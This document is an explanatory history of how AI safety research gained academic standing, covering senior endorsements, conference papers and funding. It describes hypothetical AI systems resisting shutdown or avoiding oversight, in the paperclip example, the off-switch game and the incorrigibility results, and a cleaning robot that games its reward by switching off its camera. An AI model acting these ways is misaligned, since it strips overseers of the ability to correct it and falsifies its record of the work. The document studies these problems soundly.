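# Senior Endorsement and Published Research as Sources of AI Safety's Academic Standing

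## What academic standing is and where it could come from

AI safety is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Its most disputed part began with the worry that people might lose control of very capable machines. In the early 2010s most AI researchers dismissed that worry, and the people who pressed it mostly worked outside computer science departments. Today the leading machine learning conferences routinely publish safety papers, and some of the best-known scientists in AI have called the danger serious.

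There are two common explanations for how AI safety gained academic standing. One is that senior scientists publicly endorsed concerns about AI's dangers, above all Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The other is that a growing number of peer-reviewed papers made those concerns an ordinary research topic. AI may also have improved so quickly that researchers would have changed their minds without the endorsements or the papers.

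### Safety, alignment and existential risk

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that covers any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including harm from biased software, breaches of privacy and misinformation. They also show that safety researchers often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. A largely separate community, AI ethics, studies present harms. The dispute over academic standing mainly concerns the narrower field, because critics dismissed worries about losing control of AI as science fiction.

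Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells a thought experiment by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a failure of alignment creates an existential risk. A highly intelligent system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It works out that it could turn the whole Earth into a paperclip factory, and that it should stop anyone from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. The system does this without malice, and some researchers expect the problem to be general because almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to stay switched on and gather resources.

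The choice of definition has practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's boundaries shape what its members read, whom they work with and how they judge each other's work. Boundaries also influence whom the public and politicians treat as an expert. These effects grow once journals, departments and funding bodies organize themselves around those boundaries.

### Four places to look for standing

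Academic standing is the degree to which other researchers, conferences, universities and funders treat a subject as legitimate science. It has no single measure, but one can look for it in four places.

If pollsters ask machine learning researchers the same question every few years, a shift in the answers is the most direct sign that their views have changed. But a researcher can call a problem important without ever working on it or hiring someone who does.

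Papers accepted at leading venues are firmer evidence, because acceptance requires several strangers to read the work and find it sound. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. They counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), with the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024. They defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and classified most research on the reliability of ordinary models separately. A broader definition would give higher counts in every year and possibly slower growth.

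Universities and funders show their opinion of a field by giving it money and permanent posts. These commitments are expensive and outlast fashions. But a centre funded by a sympathetic donor is weaker evidence of a discipline's judgement than a post that a department funds itself and fills in competition with other subjects.

The career disadvantages of working on AI safety are the hardest aspect of its academic standing to observe. If doctoral students who work on AI safety struggle to find academic jobs, or describe their topic under a more respectable name, then the subject lacks standing even if surveys suggest otherwise. The evidence comes mostly from interviews and personal recollections, which leave out everyone who stayed away from the subject because of these disadvantages.

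There is no reason to expect the four to rise or fall together. A reviewer can accept a good paper about the inner workings of neural networks without believing that AI threatens anybody.

### How machine learning publishes

Conference papers are the main measure of achievement in machine learning, as journal articles are in most sciences. A paper may go through several stages before a conference accepts it.

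Authors usually begin by posting a preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed, in most cases on the server arXiv. Anyone can read and cite a preprint at once, and it records the date of an idea, but posting one is not evidence that the work is good.

The next stage is often a workshop, a small specialised meeting attached to a large conference. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the three leading general venues, along with ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS (2026), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops*, reported accepting 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals. Reviewers judged the proposals partly on the quality of their organisers and speakers. Each workshop that includes papers then issues its own call for them. The conference has therefore vetted the workshop but not its papers, which normally receive much lighter review than main conference papers,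 so "presented at a NeurIPS workshop" can suggest more scrutiny than a paper received.

A main-conference paper has passed full review. Reviewers score each submission, the authors reply, and an area chair, working under senior area chairs and programme chairs, weighs the exchange. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs handled 21,575 submissions to the main track, which accepted 5,290 (24.52%). Datasets and position papers have separate tracks with their own chairs and criteria, so readers need to check which track "a NeurIPS paper" appeared in. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) reported similar figures in *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (2026), with 5,355 acceptances from 19,525 valid submissions (27.4%). Authors withdrew 5,042 papers,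 and the acceptance rate among papers that reached a decision was nearer 39%.

Machine learning also has journals, including the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which review papers year-round. Journals and conferences now overlap. For example, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) listed 88 journal papers for presentation at that year's conference.

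The organisers of NeurIPS have twice tested how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first test, in 2014, when the programme chairs sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two committees that worked independently. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the first had accepted, and the figure was 50.6% when the conference repeated the test in 2021. Committees that chose papers at random would have disagreed more often, and the 2021 result was a 35% improvement on that baseline.

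Luck affects each acceptance decision but evens out over many, so a single accepted paper is weak evidence that a subject has gained academic standing, and a few hundred are much better evidence. Prejudice does not even out, because if reviewers as a group think a topic unserious, every paper on it faces the same handicap. New topics face a further difficulty, according to the NeurIPS chairs, because even experienced reviewers may struggle with a subject whose expert community is still forming.

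### What an endorsement shows and what an accepted paper shows

A senior endorsement is a public statement by a highly regarded researcher that a concern is serious. The researcher earned that reputation by showing excellent judgement in other work, such as probabilistic reasoning or neural networks, and the audience extends some of their trust to a claim about the future of AI. Nobody referees the claim, so its force depends on the speaker, and an equally eminent colleague can offset it by stating the opposite.

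Reviewers of a paper, by contrast, judge its argument, its experiments and its relation to earlier work. At many conferences they don't know who wrote it, so a student's paper can be accepted while a famous professor's is rejected. However, reviewers check only what the paper claims, and safety papers mostly claim something much narrower than the worry that started the field, which is that AI could escape human control. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found over six years, 72% dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only 28 papers dealt with control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Reviewers who accept an interpretability paper confirm that its method is sound, but they don't confirm that AI could escape human control, a question the paper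 often doesn't raise.

An endorsement can directly support the large claim, but it comes without a check. Papers are checked before publication, though they usually support a smaller claim. This affects how much standing each can confer. A field could have hundreds of accepted papers while its founding worry remained disreputable, or a worry could win famous supporters while nobody knew how to do research on it.

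Early AI safety had little senior endorsement or published research. Burden and colleagues trace the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, to the statistician I. J. Good, and its spread to a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In the 2000s Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the worry more formally. Much of the discussion took place online, and the community kept some habits from that period. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarising an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and exchanges ideas through forums and prize competitions. Those reputations counted for little with AI researchers outside the community.

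### The starting point: the AAAI panel of 2008–09

The best record of what senior AI researchers thought before the change comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading AI society. Its president in 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. Neither Russell nor Bengio was on the panel. Its terms of reference cited Good and Vinge and included responding to concerns about a loss of human control.

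The panel's members split into three groups, held discussions by email and telephone for several months, and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. The chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), limited the parallel in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noting that the biologists had met during a moratorium and amid fast developments, whereas AI scientists found the pace of their own field somewhat disappointing.

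Horvitz and Selman reported the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" and a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that studied these matters suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to practical, shorter-term problems. But it also saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems to minimise surprises, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that its likelihood could become a technical question. Both suggestions resemble what later became AI safety research.

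The chairs published the verdict in an interim report that gives no argument or estimate to support it. Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the text, as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, in a scholarly volume on the singularity. The report's authority came from the people on the panel, so it was in effect a rival endorsement, issued before the other side had a comparable one. It is also two chairs' summary of what 25 eminent people thought, so it doesn't show what ordinary researchers thought.

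The panel did have a constructive legacy. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, names it as the root of that study, a long-running project on the effects of AI on society. About five years after Asilomar, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk, that the panel had felt no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. He wrote that sentiment had since shifted among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear after more than fifty years. This is one participant's impression, with no survey behind it, but few people were better placed to compare the two moments.

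### Four causal stories

Sociologists of science would expect Selman's explanation to be incomplete. Scott Frickel and Neil Gross published a theory in 2005 of how intellectual movements win a place in science, and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, interviewed Frickel about it. Muehlhauser's summary in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014) is that movements are more likely to arise when high-status figures are dissatisfied with the mainstream, and more likely to succeed when they have resources, places to meet recruits, and ideas framed to fit the concerns of the field they want to enter. Frickel told him that new ideas are necessary but not sufficient. The theory allows a role for both famous supporters and papers written in the field's own terms, but it does not settle which comes first. It also rests on case studies, which Frickel himself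 thought a poor basis for general conclusions.

One possible explanation is that endorsement leads to papers. A respected scientist says the worry is serious, students and funders conclude that the topic is safe to work on or fund, and research follows. If so, the literature should start growing only after the statement, by at least the year or more that a project takes from idea to publication. Growth should also start close to the endorser, among students, collaborators and people with posts at any centre the endorser founds. Russell's first public statements, in the mid-2010s, allow an early test. The explanation is much weaker if the literature was already growing at the same rate before them, or grew just as fast in places with no link to any endorser.

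Perhaps, though, papers lead to endorsement. Technical work makes a vague worry precise, senior scientists read it, and some of them are persuaded. If so, the papers should come before the endorsements, and the endorsers should be able to name the results that persuaded them. An endorser who cites something else, such as a conversation with a chatbot, is evidence against this explanation, even if many papers were available at the time.

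Endorsements and papers may also work on different audiences. Ministers, journalists and donors cannot judge a technical paper, but they can recognise a famous name. Working researchers can judge the paper, and may discount a colleague's opinions on matters beyond that colleague's own results. If so, endorsements and papers could come in either order. A prominent statement should lead to press coverage and official action but change researchers' survey answers little, while an influential paper should draw more researchers into its topic and get almost no attention elsewhere. A marked shift in researchers' views soon after a statement would be hard to explain this way.

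Finally, AI progress may drive both endorsements and published research. Burden and colleagues argue that deep learning advances after 2012 made it clearer what advanced AI might look like, which encouraged experimental safety work in place of mostly theoretical work. Progress can increase the number of papers without changing anyone's opinion about extinction, because it supplies systems worth experimenting on. If progress drives both, endorsements and papers should rise at roughly the same time after a jump in capability, with neither reliably first. Opinion should also shift among researchers who have read no safety papers and pay no attention to famous colleagues.

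Dates alone will rarely distinguish between these accounts. The steep rise that Silva and Oduro found between 2023 and 2024 came after both the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the joint statements that senior researchers signed in 2023, so it fits the progress and endorsement accounts equally well. Better evidence comes from the reasons endorsers gave for speaking out, and from comparing researchers who saw the same progress in AI but had read different work or listened to different people.

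## Stuart Russell, 2013–2019: a textbook author speaks out and founds a centre

Selman recalled that the AAAI panel felt little urgency in 2009 partly because the warnings came from outside AI. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, was harder to dismiss on that ground. Many AI researchers learned the subject from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. He told Desmond (2019), in *An interview with Dr. Stuart Russell*, that he had been asking himself on and off since the early 1990s what would happen if AI succeeded. His worry therefore predates the deep learning boom, although faster progress may have influenced when he made it public.

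### From a panel in Beijing to a newspaper article

On 9 August 2013 Russell chaired a panel in Beijing at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's oldest general conferences. His slides, *The Future of AI*, started from things his audience already believed: AI researchers want to build more intelligent systems, they think they can, and progress is accelerating. He then quoted I. J. Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Russell wrote that success would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. He ended with questions, such as what the worst plausible case was and whether researchers could affect it. He did not argue in the slides that a bad outcome was likely.

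*IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) is a panellist's account of the discussion. Joanna Bryson, who worked on AI ethics at the University of Bath, sat alongside Henry Kautz, a former president of AAAI, Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sebastian Thrun, who had served on the AAAI panel. She would have called the topic AI ethics, but Russell resisted the label. The panellists argued over whether humanity ever really faces existential threats, and Thrun was extremely optimistic. As Bryson remembered it, Russell urged AI researchers to get their act together as biologists had over biological weapons, and to do better than physicists had. Several speakers feared that the Friday-afternoon slot would mean an empty room, but the hall was fuller than for many plenary lectures. Bryson took this to mean that the attendees cared about the topic, though the turnout doesn't show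 how many of them agreed with Russell.

He next appealed to the general public in an article with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, which he published in April 2014 and The Independent ran on 1 May. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, used the film *Transcendence* to warn that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They wrote that the effects of AI depend on who controls it in the short term, and on whether anyone can control it in the long term. They also complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes. So Russell, the only AI specialist among the four, had almost no academic literature to point to when he made his best-known early statement.

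### The argument about wrong objectives

The newspaper article said that people might lose control but did not explain how. Russell (2014) supplied a mechanism that November in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge. He argued that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad for them. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

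Suppose a factory and a town share ten units of water, and a machine runs the factory with the sole objective of maximising output, which rises with every unit the factory uses. The best plan under that objective gives the factory all ten units and the town none, because leaving the town even one would lower output and the objective gives no credit for the town's supply. The designers never decided to deprive the town of water, but they left its needs out of the objective.

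Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, the factory machine would have a reason to resist being switched off, because its output would then fall to zero. In *Scientific American* in 2016, Russell rejected the common reply that people could just switch off a dangerous system, because this assumes that superintelligent machines would be "too stupid to think of that possibility".

The argument applies only to a machine whose fixed objective is wrong in some respect that matters, and which is able to anticipate its operators and stop them. No system in 2014 came close to having that ability. A reader could therefore accept every step of the argument and still think the problem too remote to work on, which was roughly the position of many of Russell's colleagues. Pollsters later showed this passage to machine learning researchers and asked whether it described an important problem.

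### The 2015 letter and the money that followed

Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, in 2014. It held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 and issued an open letter a week later. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, records over 70 signatories at launch, including Russell; Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI; all three founders of DeepMind; and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2008–09 with Selman. The letter's home page, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), also lists Selman and the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The letter eventually gathered more than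 11,000 signatures.

The letter was far milder than Russell's own statements. Its signatories recommended research to make increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial", and they came closest to the argument about objectives in the sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or a loss of control. It cites the AAAI panel as a precedent. AAAI's magazine printed it that December as *Letter to the Editor*, listing Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) as its authors.

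The more contentious material was in an attached document, also released as a paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). The paper divided the technical work on robustness into verification (did the builders build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security, and control (can people still correct a system after discovering that they built it wrong?). It presented the old worry about AI escaping control as one of several engineering problems, in language that a reviewer of software research would recognise. A signature on the letter is good evidence that the signatory thought such research worthwhile, but weak evidence that they believed AI might escape control.

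Even so, the signatures raised money. On 15 January, four days after the letter, Elon Musk announced a gift of $10 million for research grants run by the institute. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, attributes the gift to Musk seeing so much agreement, and quotes him saying that he agreed with all the leading AI researchers who called safety important. But Kumar was writing for the institute, which had an interest in this version, and Musk had already compared AI research to summoning a demon in October 2014. The letter probably influenced the timing and use of his gift more than his opinion of AI.

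By July 2015 the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and awarded them about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, which gives away much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, contributed $1,186,000 of that. The winners included Dietterich, former AAAI president Manuela Veloso and IJCAI president Francesca Rossi. Dietterich's project was about how a learning system can recognise a situation unlike anything its designers anticipated. Researchers like these could work on AI safety without changing their vocabulary or endorsing any forecast about superintelligence. Three projects, one of them at Berkeley, were about machines that learn people's preferences by watching them.

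### How deep-learning researchers received him

*AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes how the standard dismissal of AI risk changed. At first, skeptics said that only internet cranks believed in the danger. When Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates expressed concern, skeptics said that real AI experts did not share it. Russell was an obvious counterexample, and some researchers responded by narrowing the definition of an expert again.

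David Krueger, who was studying deep learning at the Université de Montréal at the time and later became a professor working on AI safety, recalls that people around him dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher. GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI", is the approach based on hand-written rules and logic that was dominant before machine learning. Krueger also remembers Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, whose neural networks had just been vindicated, playing down the danger, although all three signed the 2015 letter. This is one account, written more than a decade later by someone sympathetic to Russell, but it fits what one would expect. Russell's reputation came from a kind of AI that the new generation of researchers considered finished, so it carried less weight with them than with journalists or the officers of AAAI.

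The label was an unfair description of his research. In 2000 Russell had published, with Andrew Ng, one of the founding papers of inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning method. Ng later became the most quoted sceptic of the period.

Ng co-founded the education company Coursera and was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. By February 2015 he was comparing work on evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* carries a longer version, in which he said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat to Humanity*, he said that nearly all the economic value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, which needs large amounts of labelled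 data, and that he saw no realistic path from there to a threat to humanity. He also thought the fear was already leading policymakers to waste resources that they should spend on problems such as job losses. Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't object to other people setting up committees on the threat from AI, though he didn't care to join one.

Ng made two claims. The first was about timing, and endorsements from eminent people could only set one opinion against another on that question. The second was that nobody could usefully work on the problem yet, and a good paper could refute that.

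### The 2016 contest over expert opinion

Much of the quarrel was about what AI experts believed. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) cited surveys of researchers, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought a better sample would show less alarm. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes the single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) and asked when "we" would achieve it.

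Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September under a headline denying that experts thought superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so by that measure 92.5% of respondents supported his view.

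Russell replied in the same magazine with Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about dates, not threats. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the most prominent worriers in AI as evidence that experts weren't worried. Bostrom's surveys would have predicted the same spread of dates, so the two sets of data did not conflict. Bostrom had also asked about consequences, and more than half of those who replied among the 100 most cited AI researchers put at least a 15% chance on human-level machine intelligence turning out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's logic one should also ignore climate change, because its worst effects are decades away.

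They were right that the questionnaire could not support its headline, but their own figure is weaker evidence than it looks. "On balance bad" covers many outcomes short of extinction. Across all the groups in Bostrom's survey, only 31% of the people invited answered, a lower rate than Etzioni's, and people who already thought the subject important may have been more willing to reply.

Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that his poll had contributed unique data. He had also signed the 2015 letter, which shows that people with widely differing opinions could support it. Both sides were arguing about what percentage of decorated or highly cited scientists held particular beliefs, so they were in effect competing over endorsements, and the dispute could not show what ordinary machine learning researchers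 thought.

### The Berkeley centre

In August 2016, a month before Etzioni's article, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell. It expected the centre to help interested researchers learn about AI safety and consider a career in it, and to let people already in the field spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the subject's place within machine learning and AI. Its staff's research into the history of philanthropy had led them to believe that successful efforts to build new fields very often included founding academic centres.

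Another reason was Russell himself. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks it cared about, and considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. Few documents link an endorser's standing to research funding so directly. Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had committed most of this money or would soon do so.

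The funder also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would consider its reputation reasonably good. The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, so the centre would need other donors to reach the spending target.

The founding team was some evidence of academic acceptance beyond one donor. It included the Berkeley roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, and computer scientists from Cornell (including Selman) and Michigan. In November 2019, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over a further five years, more than double the first grant. The brief announcement doesn't include the outcome of the forecast.

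### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The paper that introduced the centre's best-known early idea was already in print when the centre opened. Conn's (2016) report on the launch, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, mentions the paper and quotes Russell saying that the Future of Life Institute had funded the group's earlier work. The Berkeley grant therefore cannot have funded this paper, but the 2015 grants that followed the open letter may have helped fund it.

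In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise its total reward, a numerical score that the designer specifies. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches someone act and infers the reward that person is pursuing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, appeared at the main NeurIPS conference in 2016. They turned the inference into a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward at every step, which depends on their actions and on a parameter θ that describes the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over it, and both try to maximise the expected sum of the shared rewards.

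The robot's task is to increase a reward it is uncertain about, using the human's behaviour as evidence. It therefore has no objective of its own that could be wrong in Russell's sense. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the human should often behave differently in this game than she would if acting alone, because her actions also teach the robot about the reward.

One of their examples involves paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose her θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips. The robot would infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, or about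 47.8. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot understands this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. She loses 0.04 on her own two items but gains more than three overall. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert who acts only for herself would miss this signal. In simulated navigation tasks, the researchers also found that robots learned more from demonstrations the human chose in order to teach.

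The model requires one human who knows exactly what she values and acts close to optimally, and solving such games exactly takes a great deal of computation. It gave the field a precise statement of a problem that Russell had until then described with stories, but it was a long way from a method engineers could apply to a large system.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, which the same four researchers presented at IJCAI in 2017, addressed the resistance to shutdown. In the game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Switching off is worth 0, and the robot's payoff equals the human's.

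Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot compares three values:

- acting immediately gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2;
- switching itself off gives 0;
- waiting gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because an informed human allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

Waiting beats acting by 4, the expected loss that the human's veto prevents. In general, a human who decides correctly gets the larger of U and 0, so the expected result of waiting, E[max(U, 0)], is at least as high as that of acting, E[U], or switching off, 0. It is strictly higher than both whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone because it would learn something from the human's decision to press it.

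The result depends on the robot's doubt about whether the action is good. If the robot is certain that it is, waiting and acting are worth the same, and any small loss from asking makes acting the better choice. In the example, a loss above 4 would make acting better despite the robot's doubt.

The human must also be reliable. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which equals the value of acting, 2, when e is 0.4. With payoffs of plus and minus 10, the robot prefers waiting only when it is more likely to be wrong than she is. A robot that is 95% sure, dealing with a human who errs 10% of the time, expects 9 from acting and 8.5 from waiting, so it acts. This is sometimes desirable, since a self-driving car shouldn't stop on a motorway whenever a toddler presses a button. But a robot that overrates its own judgement, or underrates ours, also has a reason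 to ignore the switch.

Whether the robot benefits from asking also depends on who has the information. If the example is reversed, so that the robot can see whether the action is good and the human knows only the odds, she approves every proposal because the action is worth 2 on average. The robot gets an average of 6 by acting when the action is good and switching itself off when it is bad, but only 2 by asking. Garber and colleagues, including Russell, analysed such cases in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025) and found that a robot may have reason to avoid oversight even when both players are perfectly rational.

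The most important objection for safety is that the robot's starting beliefs may be mistaken. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's error in specifying the possible rewards removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the robot gives zero probability to the preferences people actually have, no amount of evidence will lead it to them, and it will interpret a press of the switch as a human slip. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the related point that once the robot has learned all it can from people, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer. If it has learned wrongly, it will resist correction just as the old kind of machine would. The theorem therefore offers the least protection when engineers have made a mistake of this sort, which is when they would most need the off switch.

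### Who took the papers up

Both papers passed full review at leading general conferences, which counts against Ng's claim that nobody could work productively on the problem. Other groups responded quickly. In 2017, Tobias Wängberg and colleagues, including Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, reworked the off-switch game to cover more general assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes. The same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind noted that their method for training systems from human preferences could be seen as an instance of the cooperative game.

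These examples also show that the uptake was limited. Hutter's group and Carey belonged to circles that already took the long-term danger seriously, and researchers at Berkeley did much of the further development, including a faster algorithm at the ICML conference in 2018. Christiano's method became central to training chatbots, but it dropped the feature that mattered most to Russell, the system's continuing uncertainty about what people want. The off-switch result requires that uncertainty. Developers instead fit a reward model to people's comparisons of outputs and then train the system to score highly on it as though it were correct.

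Careers are another sign of standing. Hadfield-Menell, who led both papers as a student, joined the MIT faculty in 2021. This is a single case from a famous department, but it shows that a doctorate on making robots accept an off switch did not rule out an academic job.

### *Human Compatible*

Russell brought the argument and the research together in *Human Compatible*, which Viking published in October 2019. He argued that the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and it optimises it, works only if the objective is complete and correct or if people can easily reset the machine. He instead proposed three principles, which a review for AI and Faith reproduces. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.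 These principles restate the cooperative game in plain words. Russell had complained in 2014 that almost nobody was studying the problem, and by 2019 he could offer a research programme, though much of it came from his own group.

He also answered the Mars comparison. The Next Web reports his reply that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends partly on how long it will take to find a solution, as well as on when the problem will arrive. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes him giving a timeline of about eighty years, which Russell called more conservative than the typical AI researcher's, and cautioning that a single conceptual breakthrough might bring superintelligence quite suddenly. Hanson took him to be asking only that a few people look into the matter. A reader could accept that request without believing that the AI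 of 2019 was close to dangerous, so Russell's case did not depend on recent progress the way many later endorsements did.

The book reached well beyond computer science. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype* found it more practical and down-to-earth than other books on the subject, and Bengio was among its readers. Open Philanthropy, which funded Russell's research, also helped spread his endorsement by paying a publicity firm $17,000 to promote the book. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) described it as "crystallized proof that top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". Although only one top scientist had written the book, the description shows how readers outside the field used Russell's name as evidence of wider support among scientists.

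## Concrete Problems in AI Safety and the papers written for machine learning researchers, 2016–2022

Andrew Ng had said that he didn't know how to work productively on the danger from AI. Russell's group was answering him with game theory. In June 2016 six researchers proposed a list of experiments instead. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five problems that a machine learning group could start studying with the simulators and methods it already had. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. John Schulman worked at OpenAI, a laboratory then six months old, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley.

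### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

The subject of the paper is accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. A designer may give a system the wrong objective. Or the objective may be right but too expensive to check often. Or the system may have the right objective and still do harm while it is learning, or because its training data were poor. To illustrate these failures, Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that cleans an office:

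- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns its reward for seeing no mess switches off its camera, or covers the mess with something it can't see through.
- **Scalable oversight.** Nobody has time to check every item the robot throws away, so it must learn from occasional checks that a stray sweet wrapper is rubbish and a stray phone is not.
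- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Harsh chemicals that worked well on factory floors damage an office.

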